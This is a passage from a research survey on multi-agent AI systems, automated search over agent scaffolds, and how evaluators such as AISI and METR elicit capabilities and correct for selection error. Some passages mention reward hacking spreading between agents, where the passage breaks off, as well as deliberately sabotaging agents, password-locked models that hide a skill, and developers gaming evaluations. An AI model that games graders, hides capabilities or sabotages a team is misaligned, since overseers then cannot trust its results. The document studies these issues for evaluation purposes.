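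Kim and colleagues also report that the equation picks the best arrangement 87% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a method based only on model ability. In January 2026, when the study covered 180 combinations, they described this as success on unseen tasks. In later versions, they describe it as success on held-out configurations, which come from the same benchmarks as the data used to fit the equation. They acknowledge that predicting scores on an entirely new benchmark is much harder.

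The equation did badly at choosing arrangements for three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus.

| Model | Single agent | Arrangement with the highest predicted score | Its actual score | Best actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 | Hybrid | 0.39 | 0.48 (manager or debate) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.36 | Hybrid | 0.44 | 0.50 (debate) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.34 | Hybrid | 0.40 | 0.48 (manager) |

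The equation predicted 0.56 for the hybrid team with all three models. Following it would have led to scores 6 to 9 points below those of the best arrangement, and GPT-5.2 would have done better alone. These results cover only three models on one benchmark, but an evaluator faces a similar situation when a new model arrives. A short trial of each arrangement would probably be a safer guide than the equation.

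### Six multi-agent systems with the same model

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six published multi-agent systems with a single agent in a common framework, BenchAgent. All had access to the same tools. In the main experiment, they ran each system three times with GPT-4.1 on 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks of mathematics, reading, coding and other skills. They also ran each system on the 165 tasks of GAIA, once with GPT-4.1 and once with the open model Qwen3-32B.

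| System | Ten benchmarks | Tokens on the ten benchmarks, relative to the single agent | GAIA, GPT-4.1 | GAIA, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 1.00 | 37.6% | 30.9% |
| EvoAgent (evolves its agents' prompts) | 79.7% | 1.27 | 36.4% | 24.2% |
| ChatEval (discussion between roles) | 74.9% | 4.34 | 38.2% | 19.4% |
| LLM-Debate (debate) | 74.7% | 1.39 | 37.0% | 17.6% |
| Jarvis (a controller with task executors) | 69.3% | 0.36 | 46.7% | 26.1% |
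| CAMEL (agents in fixed roles) | 68.6% | 0.33 | 39.4% | 25.5% |
| AutoGen (conversation) | 67.9% | 0.49 | 35.8% | 18.8% |

Only EvoAgent beat the single agent on the ten benchmarks, by about 3 points in each run. The systems had the same step limits each time they ran the basic agent, but they could run it a different number of times, so their total token use varied widely. ChatEval and LLM-Debate used more tokens than the single agent and scored lower, so they showed no overall gain from organisation under the PACE rule. EvoAgent also used more tokens, so the rule does not count its lead as a gain from organisation. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen used less than half as many tokens as the single agent, so it is unclear how they would compare at an equal budget.

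Scores differed much more on individual benchmarks than in the overall averages. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, they ranged from 53.0% for Jarvis to 94.6% for EvoAgent, and the single agent scored 78.3%. ChatEval raised the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 63.1% to 85.3%, but lowered the score on AIME competition mathematics from 48.9% to 4.4%. Using the best system for each benchmark would give an average of 83.9%, 7.3 points above the single agent and 4.2 points above EvoAgent.

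Some losses came from how a system handled its answers. In one ChatEval run on grade-school mathematics, Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the final output on 371 problems. The system turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected six wrong ones. In at least one case, agents still had the correct answer, but the final output omitted it.

On GAIA with GPT-4.1, Jarvis solved 77 tasks while using fewer tokens than the single agent, which solved 62. If the difference is real, it would count as a gain over the single agent under the PACE rule. But a simple unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.09, and Jarvis was the best of six systems tested, so chance remains a plausible explanation. With Qwen3-32B, all six systems scored below the single agent.

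Fu and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 in a Claude Code workflow that created agents as needed, and it solved 110 of the 165 GAIA tasks (66.7%). This workflow had a different runtime and limits, so its higher score cannot be attributed to its organisation. The result does show that GPT-4.1 can score well above 37.6% or 46.7% on GAIA.

Other comparisons differ just as much. *TeamBench* (2026) found that teams rarely beat single agents on average across 13 models, and that the gain depended strongly on how well the model did alone. *ST-Bench* (Cheng, Dong and Chen, 2026) found that nine of ten multi-agent configurations beat the cheapest single-agent baseline on scientific data analysis with GPT-5. The best configuration scored nearly three times as high as that baseline, mostly because it produced usable numbers for more questions, and took about four times as long. When both systems produced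 usable numbers, the numbers were similar in quality, so a single agent that checked its output and tried again might have closed much of the gap.

### How effects vary with the model and the price

The best arrangement for a task can also change with the model. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score the same on the general measure of ability that Kim and colleagues used. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 led by nine points when both worked alone, but Gemini 3 Pro led by two when each had its best team. Starace found the largest gains on harder questions for the strongest Claude model, so stronger models do not always gain less. The best team size can also vary. In tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while debates among Gemini 2.5 Pro agents did best with fewer.

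Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost for 18 models on several benchmarks, to study how scaffolds interact with models. Many of the models ran in both a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for the benchmark. On GAIA, switching to the specialised scaffold made some models cheaper and more accurate but others worse. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests data-driven scientific work, a scaffold that let the model debug its own code made every model cheaper and more accurate.

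In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold each year, so a hundredfold saving equals roughly two years of progress. They also saw some signs that certain scaffolds work better at low budgets and others at high ones.

Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy than models did, after accounting for price and benchmark. This does not show that organisation matters more than the model, because the scaffolds also differed in their tools, prompts and memory, and the data could not separate these effects. Most scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark, and those designed for a benchmark may have fitted its tasks too closely. The result also depends on which models and scaffolds the leaderboard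 included. If it had included weaker models, models would probably have explained a larger share of the variation.

Changing the scaffold substantially reordered the models on most of the benchmarks, so a ranking from one scaffold may not identify the model with the highest potential. To predict ordinary performance, Gundlach and colleagues recommend using the scaffold that people will deploy. To measure a model's maximum capability, they recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best result.

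## Automated search over designs

An evaluator who runs scaffolds by hand can cover only a few of the possible designs. Since 2024, researchers have written programs that propose designs, test them and use the results to decide what to try next.

### The size of the space

A team of five agents has 5 × 4 = 20 possible one-way links. Each link is either present or absent, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 connection patterns. In general, d possible links allow 2^d topologies, which *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (2026) describes as too many to search directly. If the five agents are interchangeable copies, only 9,608 patterns are distinct, because the rest differ from these only in which copy is in which position. But if each agent can have any of ten prompts, there are about 100 billion combinations of links and prompts, not counting choices of tools, models or budget.

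Testing every design would be expensive, even with only five agents. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paid an average of $0.0064 to run one design on one logic puzzle, using small models. At that price, running all of the roughly one million five-agent patterns on 20 puzzles would cost about $134,000.

### The search loop

Most search programs follow the same loop, which *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) calls sample-evaluate-iterate.

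1. Represent a design in a form that a program can edit, such as a graph or a piece of code.
2. Pick one or more earlier designs and propose a change. For the board-member task, this might be a new agent that checks each name against the company's latest filing.
3. Run the new design on a set of development tasks.
4. Score it, and store the score with the design.
5. Keep or discard the design as a starting point for later changes, and repeat until the budget runs out.
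6. Run the winner on tasks that the search never used, because the best of many development scores is partly luck.

The methods differ mainly in what they may change and in what they learn from each test.

### Writing code, learning links and tuning prompts

ADAS, the method in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), has a language model write each new design as code. The model, called the *meta agent*, reads an archive of earlier designs, describes a new idea and programs it, then reviews the result twice to check that it is novel. ADAS then runs the design on validation tasks. If the code fails, the meta agent has up to five attempts to repair it. Code can express loops, conditions and any number of agents, so ADAS can in principle produce almost any design.

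GPTSwarm, also from 2024, keeps the agents fixed and learns which links between them to use. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that each possible link starts with a probability of 0.5. In each round, GPTSwarm draws teams at random using these probabilities, runs them on a batch of tasks and scores each answer 0 or 1. It then raises the probability of links associated with higher scores.

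To keep each probability p between 0 and 1, GPTSwarm stores it as p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and adjusts θ. For M sampled teams, the estimated direction of improvement for one link is

(1/M) Σᵢ uᵢ(xᵢ − p),

where uᵢ is team i's score and xᵢ is 1 if the team had the link and 0 if it did not. Suppose the program draws four teams. Both teams with the link succeed, and one of the two without it does. The sum is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, and dividing by four gives 0.125. With a step size of 1, θ rises from 0 to 0.125 and p from 0.50 to 0.53. Every link in a successful team gets the same reward, even a useless one, so GPTSwarm needs many samples to tell them apart.

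MASS first improves the prompts of individual agents, then searches over ways to connect them, and finally adjusts the prompts of the assembled team. In *Multi-Agent Design* (2025), MASS beat GPTSwarm by 8% on MATH and 6% on HumanEval. The prompt stages contributed more than the search over connections. GPTSwarm's search mostly removed connections from a fully connected team, which saved computation but helped accuracy less.

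### One tree search, step by step

ADAS keeps its earlier designs in a plain list. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argued in *AFlow* that this makes the search inefficient, and arranged the designs in a tree instead. Each node is a complete workflow, and each branch is an edit that turned one workflow into another. AFlow keeps the model and its settings fixed, and searches over the prompts and the code that connects the model calls. It also provides ready-made building blocks, such as voting, or review followed by revision.

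Cadet and colleagues published the record of one AFlow search on navigation puzzles written in ordinary language. GPT-5.4 designed the workflows and the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano ran them. The search began by scoring a simple workflow on 20 puzzles, then repeated four steps.

1. *Selection.* The program picks a parent from the four best workflows so far.
2. *Expansion.* GPT-5.4 reads the parent's code and score history and proposes an edit, such as adding a debate or rewriting a prompt.
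3. *Evaluation.* The program runs the edited workflow on the same 20 puzzles.
4. *Backpropagation.* The program records the score and cost in the tree, where later rounds can use them.

The chance of selecting workflow i as the parent is

P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp[α(sᵢ − s_max)] / Σⱼ exp[α(sⱼ − s_max)].

Here n is the number of candidates, sᵢ is a candidate's score and s_max is the best score among them. The first term gives every candidate an equal chance, and the second favours high scores. AFlow sets λ = 0.2 and α = 0.4. Suppose four candidates score 60, 58, 55 and 50 points out of 100. The exponentials are 1, 0.449, 0.135 and 0.018, which add up to 1.603. The best workflow's chance is 0.05 + 0.8 × 1/1.603 = 0.55, and the others have chances of 0.27, 0.12 and 0.06. The search still sometimes selects a weaker workflow because its descendants may turn out better. Writing the same scores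 as fractions (0.60, 0.58, 0.55 and 0.50) would give each candidate a chance of about 0.25, so the search would hardly favour good designs.

In the first six rounds of the recorded search, GPT-5.4 tried single patterns, including a chain of calls, parallel agents with an aggregator, and a debate. From round 7 it combined two patterns. The best workflow came in round 16 and solved 18 of the 20 puzzles, but the other four workflows from the last five rounds each solved 15 or fewer. Because scores do not climb steadily, AFlow returns the best workflow it has found rather than the last one.

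In 2024, AFlow scored on average 5.7% higher than designs made by hand and 19.5% higher than earlier automated methods across six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and reading. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that a 20-round AFlow search on the paper's own specialised tasks cost about $44.

### A new system for each query

ADAS, AFlow, GPTSwarm and MASS each search for one design to use on a whole set of tasks. *Dynamic Harness Search* (Sagar, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces SHIFT, which builds a new system for every query. Running several candidates per query would take a lot of compute, so a small local model, the *architect*, predicts a score for each one. The score combines the chance of success with penalties for tokens, time, and extra agents and tools. The architect learns from designs that SHIFT runs during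 training.

For a new query, the search starts from a single agent without tools. Each action adds an agent, a feedback link, an instruction or a tool. From a partial design s, the search follows the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(a | s) · √N(s) / [1 + N(s, a)].

Q is the average predicted value of designs reached through that action, P is the architect's initial preference for it, and N counts visits. With c = 1 and N(s) = 16, adding a verifier with Q = 0.60, P = 0.2 and 11 visits scores 0.60 + 0.2 × 4/12 = 0.67. Adding Python with Q = 0.55, P = 0.3 and 4 visits scores 0.55 + 0.3 × 4/5 = 0.79. The search therefore tries Python next, even though the verifier has the higher Q. The search finishes before any candidate runs on the query.

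SHIFT has two modes. SHIFT-search runs the design at the end of the most-visited path, and SHIFT-value runs the candidate with the highest predicted value, which tends to be cheaper. Sagar and colleagues compared both with 17 other methods on 9,193 tasks from six benchmarks, using Gemini 3.5 Flash throughout. The table shows some of the results. OfficeQA consists of questions about long financial documents.

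| Method | Six-benchmark average | OfficeQA | GAIA | Tokens relative to a direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 45.5% | 8.9% | 4.6% | 1.0 |
| DSPy-GEPA (tunes the prompts of a fixed program) | 66.5% | 11.4% | 29.4% | 2.5 |
| ReAct (single agent with tools) | 66.4% | 16.3% | 33.3% | 12.3 |
| Trace (revises a workflow using feedback) | 72.7% | 29.3% | 53.6% | 40.8 |
| SHIFT-value | 74.5% | 39.0% | 64.7% | 27.7 |
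| SHIFT-search | 79.9% | 59.3% | 68.6% | 84.3 |

SHIFT's advantage comes almost entirely from OfficeQA and GAIA. On short mathematics, reading and coding tasks, a single agent does nearly as well as any other method. On spreadsheet tasks, DSPy-GEPA outscored SHIFT-search, 95.3% to 87.8%.

SHIFT-value beat Trace with 32% fewer tokens, so extra run-time computation does not explain its lead. The comparison with a single agent is less clear because SHIFT-search used about seven times as many tokens as ReAct, and Sagar and colleagues did not test a single agent with a budget that large. The token counts also exclude the training of a separate architect for each benchmark.

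The tree search reduced token use but did not raise accuracy. Without it, when the trained architect took its preferred action at every step, the average score was 79.8% and the designs used about 40% more tokens. An architect trained on grade-school problems also helped on harder mathematics, where SHIFT solved 418 of 500 problems (83.6%) and a single agent solved 406 (81.2%).

### Credit for individual agents

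GPTSwarm rewards every link in a successful team equally. *Credit Where Credit Is Due* (Tritthart and Zehle, 2026) addresses this with Contrastive Attribution Topology Search (CATS), which draws teams from a fixed pool of specialist agents and runs them on the same tasks. A language model then compares the transcripts and gives each agent a credit between −1 (harmful) and 1 (helpful).

An agent's advantage, A, is its credit minus the average credit on that task, averaged over tasks. CATS adds ηA to the θ of each link that led to the agent, where η is the step size. If a tester's credit is 0.6 on a task where the average is 0.2, its advantage is 0.4. With η = 1, the probability of a link that led to it rises from 0.50 to 0.60. CATS removes links that become unlikely, along with agents that no link reaches.

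Tritthart and Zehle ran each search for four rounds on two sets of coding tasks and tested the winners on 100 new tasks from each set. The agents used a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. The scores are averages over three runs.

| System | BigCodeBench | Tokens per task | MBPP | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent (ReAct) | 39.7% | 4,700 | 76.7% | 3,000 |
| Team designed by hand | 40.3% | 9,600 | 80.3% | 4,200 |
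| Random search | 35.0% | 8,700 | 80.3% | 18,800 |
| Search using team scores only | 42.7% | 14,700 | 79.0% | 22,200 |
| CATS | 48.0% | 6,700 | 80.7% | 5,300 |

CATS found smaller teams than the other searches, and it used 28% to 35% fewer tokens while searching than the search guided only by team scores. Its 5.3-point lead over that search on BigCodeBench is about as large as the standard deviation between runs. CATS also used a 31-billion-parameter model to assign credits, which the score-only search lacked. The single agent used fewer tokens than the CATS team, so under the PACE rule these results cannot establish a gain from organisation.

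Three of the six coding teams that CATS selected had no links between agents, though their members could affect one another through shared files. Tritthart and Zehle conclude that choosing the right agents helped, but do not claim a benefit from the links.

In a test of CATS on multi-step questions, six of the ten available agents had prompts designed to sabotage the team. CATS excluded all six in every run and scored 59.7%. Random search kept two of them on average but scored nearly as well, at 57.7%. A search based only on scores can therefore select a team with hostile members.

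### Rewriting the whole scaffold

*HARNESSFLOW* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches over complete scaffolds, including the tools, memory and stopping rules. As in AFlow, each node of the search tree is a full design. To create a new design, a coding agent (Codex, running GPT-5.5) edits an existing one, the parent, after reading its code, scores and logs. The rule for choosing a parent gives 65% of its weight to a high score and 35% to having few direct descendants.

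The search tried 15 new scaffolds on each of six benchmarks, using GPT-5.4-mini to do the tasks. It ran every scaffold five times on about 100 validation tasks, then tested the best one on about 200 others.

| Scaffold | Average score on unseen tasks | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 58.6% | $0.45 |
| Codex | 64.8% | $0.56 |
| Meta-Harness (same editor and number of attempts, no tree) | 65.5% | $0.35 |
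| HarnessFlow | 69.5% | $0.23 |

HarnessFlow's scaffold was cheaper to run and more accurate than the scaffold the search started from on four of the six benchmarks. The winning scaffolds averaged 74.2% on the validation tasks, but some of their apparent gain disappeared on new tasks.

These costs exclude the search. Testing 16 scaffolds five times on all 597 validation tasks takes 47,760 runs. At the per-task costs of the starting and final scaffolds, those runs come to roughly $11,000 to $22,000, mostly for BrowseComp-Plus, plus the cost of the coding agent.

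The selection rule seemed to matter. On three benchmarks, the mixed rule averaged 79.3%, compared with 73.9% for a rule based only on scores and 73.7% for one based only on the number of descendants. But the reported spread comes from running each finished scaffold five times, not from repeating the search, so a lucky edit could account for part of the difference.

### Training the designer

*MetaAgent-X* (2026) trains one model both to design teams and to act as the agents in them, whereas Moonshot's Agent Swarm trained only the manager. For each training question, the model writes four designs and runs each one four times. A design's reward is its average score over its four runs, which reduces the effect of luck, and training favours designs that score above the average of the four designs. Training alternates between improving the design and improving its execution.

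The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on six mathematics and coding benchmarks. With Qwen3-8B, the trained system averaged 38.3%, compared with 27.2% for a single agent and 29.1% for a single agent trained by reinforcement learning on the same problem mixture. With Qwen3-4B, the corresponding scores were 34.2%, 21.4% and 29.0%.

Before reinforcement learning, MetaAgent-X also learned from about 11,000 examples written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. This step alone brought Qwen3-8B to 32.2%, above the trained single agent. The paper doesn't mention such examples in describing the single agent, so some of the advantage may come from the stronger teacher. The designed teams can also make more model calls than a single agent. The paper reports using eight H200 processors but gives no total training cost.

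Further tests with Qwen3-8B separated the two roles.

| What reinforcement learning trained | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (examples only) | 37.3% | 27.0% |
| Design | 38.6% | 27.5% |
| Execution | 39.6% | 30.7% |
| Both, in alternation | 44.8% | 32.0% |

Training only the designer added about one point in mathematics and half a point in coding. The designs were simple. For at least 70% of AIME competition problems, the designer chose one agent to solve the problem and another to criticise the solution. On APPS, an easier coding benchmark, it used a single agent 55% of the time.

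### Regularities in 28,568 workflows

A search normally keeps only the best design, but Cadet and colleagues kept them all to find out what good designs have in common. They ran 1,701 AFlow searches on puzzles from Enigmata, a collection in which a program checks each answer. After they removed broken workflows and four puzzles that no workflow solved, 28,568 workflows on 26 puzzles remained. Evaluating the workflows cost about $4,454, not counting the cost of the model that designed them.

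The agents were GPT-5.4-mini or GPT-5.4-nano, had no tools and could make at most 20 calls per puzzle. The designer combined six patterns:

- a chain of calls to one agent;
- independent agents whose answers an aggregator combines;
- agents who take turns adding to a shared document;
- a debate;
- a coordinator who directs workers over several rounds;
- a debate with a moderator.

An AI agent then looked for features of the code and prompts that predicted a workflow's score. Over 300 trials, it wrote programs to extract features and fitted statistical models, with a penalty for each feature used. Workflows from one search descend from one another, so Cadet and colleagues set aside whole searches for the final test. They reported results for the 13 puzzles on which scores were predictable enough to study.

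The table gives the median difference in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, between workflows with and without each feature. For the prompt features, it compares workflows above and below the median for the puzzle.

| Feature | Searches used to find it | Held-out searches | Held-out puzzles with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with independent agents and an aggregator | −0.036 | −0.045 | 4 of 12 |
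| Includes a shared document | +0.072 | +0.135 | 6 of 10 |
| Has longer prompts | +0.073 | +0.118 | 6 of 13 |
| Has more placeholders that insert context into prompts | +0.102 | +0.059 | 7 of 13 |

All the clear effects were in the direction shown. The shared document helped almost equally in the original and held-out searches on the ten puzzles tested in both, with median effects of 0.138 and 0.135. It seems to help nearly twice as much in the held-out searches overall because three puzzles had too few workflows to test there.

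Workflows that used a shared document cost an average of $0.25 to run on 20 puzzles, compared with $0.12 for those that didn't. The extra spending probably doesn't fully explain their higher scores, though. Workflows consisting only of a shared document scored an average of 0.25 at a cost of $0.20, while those consisting only of a coordinator and workers scored an average of 0.15 at $0.21. This comparison is rough because the two groups may have covered different mixes of puzzles.

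The results for prompts are harder to interpret, because long prompts may partly reflect how many rounds of improvement a workflow has been through. Later rounds of a search tend to start from better parent workflows and give the designer more chances to add detail to the prompts. Cadet and colleagues do not claim that length by itself raises scores.

It is also unclear whether the regularities hold for other tasks, other models or agents with tools. The held-out searches used the same puzzles, designer and models as the searches that produced the hypotheses, so they show only that the regularities recur when AFlow runs again.

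### Topology or prompts

On the evidence so far, prompts and tools account for more of the gains than topology. In Sagar and colleagues' experiment, DSPy-GEPA, which changes only the prompts of a fixed program, raised the program's average from 61.1% to 66.5% with almost no increase in tokens. More than half of the gain came from spreadsheets. Four edits, none of which added an agent, raised HarnessFlow's best scaffold for repairing software from 67.6% to 79.2% on validation tasks. The edits added a search of the code's history, fixed a compatibility problem, improved code lookup and shortened oversized submissions.

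In the workflow study, features of the orchestration code, together with puzzle type and difficulty, predicted workflow scores with a validation R² of 0.521. Adding features of the prompts raised this to 0.638. The first figure reflects large differences in puzzle difficulty as well as topology, but the increase means that two workflows with the same topology can score differently in ways their prompts help predict.

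Prompts, tools and topology can also depend on one another. Sagar and colleagues restricted what SHIFT could change on 500 multi-step questions. It scored 60.3% when it could add only instructions, 67.9% when it could add only tools, and 69.4% when it could change everything. Most of the benefit on these questions came from tools. Comparing topologies with the same short prompt for every team may still underrate a topology that needs more detailed instructions.

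### Searched designs and simple baselines

Later studies have rerun the early methods alongside single agents and teams with fixed designs. In *MANTA*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several of the early methods on five benchmarks with Gemma 4 31B. The table combines their averages with those from *MetaAgent-X* and from Sagar and colleagues.

| Model | Single agent | Best fixed team | AFlow | ADAS | MASS | GPTSwarm |
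|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.3% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 68.2% | 62.5% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.2% | – | 24.1% | 20.4% | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.4% | – | 22.5% | 20.3% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66.4% | 67.6% | 43.4% | – | – | 64.0% |

Only ADAS with Gemma beat the best fixed team, and its 2-point lead was three questions out of 150. The AFlow workflows tested with Gemini scored zero on spreadsheets because they could only answer in text. *MetaAgent-X* mostly reused workflows that AFlow and ADAS had already found. Its results therefore suggest that a searched design may not suit a new model, but they are weaker evidence that a fresh search would fail.

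GPTSwarm has the clearest negative result. With Gemini, it scored 2.4 points below the ReAct agent and used nearly five times as many tokens, so it cannot count as an overall gain under the PACE rule.

The workflow study compares its workflows only with single answers, not with a baseline of equal cost. Single answers averaged 7% for GPT-5.4-nano, 15% for GPT-5.4-mini and 24% for GPT-5.4 over the study's 26 puzzles. The average workflow, which could make up to 20 calls to the two smaller models, scored 17%. The best workflows scored far higher, but the study reports their scores on the same 20 puzzles that the search used to select them.

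HarnessFlow provides the best evidence that search can beat a simple baseline without a larger budget at run time, although its gains came mainly from better engineering rather than more agents. None of these studies gave a single agent or a majority vote as much computation as the search and the final design used together.

Search can still uncover ability that standard designs miss. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks, Huang and colleagues' single agent and best fixed team both scored 41.1%, while the search method ADAS scored 66.7%. But on BrowseComp, the best fixed team scored 64.4% and ADAS scored 48.9%. Huang and colleagues' own method, MANTA, revises the team while it works, for example by splitting an overloaded agent's job among several. It had the highest overall average, 74.0%, but scored only 43.3% on WorkBench.

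## How evaluators search, and how to read the best score they find

Researchers who build search programs usually want a better system, while evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities want to know what a skilled user could get a model to do. AISI and METR have both published their methods, which rely mainly on engineers who read through failures and adjust a scaffold by hand.

### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

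AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that its research teams share. It lists five kinds of technique: better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, agent scaffolds, and multi-agent organisation, in which model instances critique or debate one another.

Suppose an AISI researcher wants to know whether a manager with workers would raise a model's score on hacking tasks. The researcher would apply the checklist roughly as follows.

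1. Choose a baseline, such as the same model working alone with the same tools.
2. Decide on the type of analysis, for example a paired comparison of the two arrangements on the same tasks.
3. Run a pilot study on a few tasks to find bugs and see how much scores vary.
4. Separate the tasks used for tuning from the tasks used for the final test. Check that no test answers have leaked into the prompts, and that the two sets are similar enough for the tuning to carry over.
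5. Improve both arrangements. This means fixing egregious failures, checking that agents use their tools properly, and exhausting the prompting techniques that might help.
6. Write up the result in the shared format, even if the team did no better, so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

AISI groups these practices under scientific rigour, craftsmanship and knowledge sharing. It does not prescribe a fixed order, and it treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms. Two careful researchers could therefore follow the checklist, build different agent teams and get different scores.

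AISI also uses elicitation to model particular attackers, who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computation. It cites multi-agent frameworks as a method that needs more computation, so a score from a large team of agents may overstate what a poorly funded attacker could do. But skill is becoming less of a barrier, because products such as Claude Code can start subagents without any work by the user.

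### METR's tuning before the test

METR's 2024 guidelines also separate tuning from testing. The evaluator runs the model on a development set, reads the failures, fixes the most important causes and repeats. They can stop tuning once no spurious failures remain and they have addressed every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they can stop after addressing the five biggest causes. The evaluator then runs the model on the test set, where they may still fix bugs but must leave "real" failures as they are.

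An evaluator with several versions of a scaffold, such as a manager-worker team and a debate, should run them all, or justify a shortlist, and use the one that performs best. METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a reference model, and suggests checking it with a "password-locked" model, which shows a certain skill only when the prompt contains a password. Such a model can serve as the positive control described in the first section.

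METR's effort varied widely between models in its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It spent two to three engineer-weeks each on OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the other models used the same scaffolding with minor changes at most. METR calls its results a reasonable lower bound and warns that some models may be more capable than they appeared.

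o1 ran in an early version of Triframe because it struggled with tools and with feedback from its environment. Before each action, the model wrote a plan, three proposals that followed the plan and three that ignored it. It then gave each proposal two scores between −2 and 2, and the scaffold ran the one with the highest average. The six proposals gave the model some variety without a team of agents working in parallel.

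Over 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what METR would have paid a human expert for the same work. Teams of agents that used several times as many tokens could therefore still have been cheaper than a person.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's current evaluation routine. Staff use a small development set to choose a scaffold, then run each task in a larger test set six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. The runs should take about a day, but repairs and review extend the process to at least one or two weeks. METR also tested commercial scaffolds with two models and found no clear advantage, which gives some support to its default choices for those models.

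### Outside scaffolds and tests with teams

An evaluator's staff may share habits that lead them to overlook good designs. In November 2024, AISI offered to buy or license outsiders' scaffolds that improved performance on planning, execution and coding. Applicants first proposed an idea, and those selected then built it in Inspect, AISI's testing platform. The programme also offered to pay for new dangerous-capability tests, with expected rewards of £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task. The announcement gives only the competition's terms, so it is not evidence that outside scaffolds raised any scores.

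Of the results covered so far, Anthropic's search for software flaws comes closest to testing a team for a dangerous capability. In that search, 45 peer agents with a forum generated 27 million tokens and found 266 flaws. The team scores in Anthropic's system cards are for general skills, namely web research and rebuilding programs. AISI's study of token budgets did not test any teams.

### Luck in the best score

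The size of the selection error mentioned in the first section depends on how many configurations and tasks the evaluator uses. If a configuration's true success rate is p and an evaluator tests it once on each of m tasks, the standard error of its score is

√[p(1 − p)/m].

With p = 0.5 and m = 50, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points. Suppose 20 configurations are equally good and their errors are independent. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the highest-scoring configuration would score about 63% on average, although its true rate is 50%.

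The errors are not independent when every configuration faces the same tasks. If the set happens to contain easy tasks, all the scores rise together, which does not help one configuration beat another. Let p_t be the chance of success on task t. The variance of a single result then splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var(p_t) + mean of p_t(1 − p_t).

The random error in a configuration's score comes partly from the choice of tasks and partly from luck in individual runs. If the same tasks are hard for all configurations, only the second source of error affects which one wins.

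METR's data show roughly how large each part can be. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent has a 50% chance of success on each mixed task, the total variance of 0.25 splits into 0.167 from the choice of tasks and 0.083 from luck in the runs. Only the luck in the runs matters for picking a winner, so the relevant standard error is 4.1 points rather than 7.1. Running each task six times reduces it to 1.7.

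The table shows how far the best score would exceed the true rate, on average, if all the configurations were equally good.

| Configurations tried | Independent errors | Same 50 tasks, one run each | Same 50 tasks, six runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 points | 5 points | 2 points |
| 20 | 13 points | 8 points | 3 points |
| 100 | 18 points | 10 points | 4 points |

The last two columns are probably too optimistic for a search over different kinds of organisation. Teams and single agents often solve different tasks, so the choice of tasks can favour one over the other. Extra runs also can't correct for an unusually easy or hard set of tasks. In this example, the choice of 50 tasks adds an error of about 5.8 points that all the configurations share.

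Evaluators usually correct for selection error by running the winning design once on tasks that were not used in the search. The resulting score has no selection error, although it still has the ordinary error of a single measurement. Selection error returns if the evaluator then tries another design on the same tasks and reports the better score.

A good design can score below a worse one by chance, and testing only the top scorer on held-out tasks will not reveal this. Suppose one configuration has a true success rate of 60% and the other 19 have 50%. With independent errors and 50 tasks, the best configuration comes first only about 35% of the time. In the other cases, the held-out test would accurately measure a worse design. A second round that tested the top five on new tasks would include the best configuration about 75% of the time.

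### Searching too narrowly

Selection error makes a model look more capable than it is, so it makes evaluators less likely to conclude wrongly that the model can't do a task. Searching too narrowly makes the model look less capable than it is, so the evidence for that conclusion looks stronger than it should.

Kim and colleagues' financial-analysis results show how large this error can be. Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50% on that test. Single agents averaged 35%, but teams with a manager averaged 63%, which would have triggered the safeguards. If an evaluator had tested only single agents, adding more tasks, more runs and a held-out set would only have measured the 35% more precisely.

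A developer that wants a low score also has a reason to stop searching early or to be selective about which runs count. Under METR's guidelines, a much lower score after the evaluator removes or repeats runs is evidence of gaming. Each failed run should also come with an explanation, so that a third party can check whether the evaluator tried to fix failures of that kind during tuning.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

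A high score may also come from *reward hacking*, which means passing by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. Teams may be especially prone to it because agents can copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

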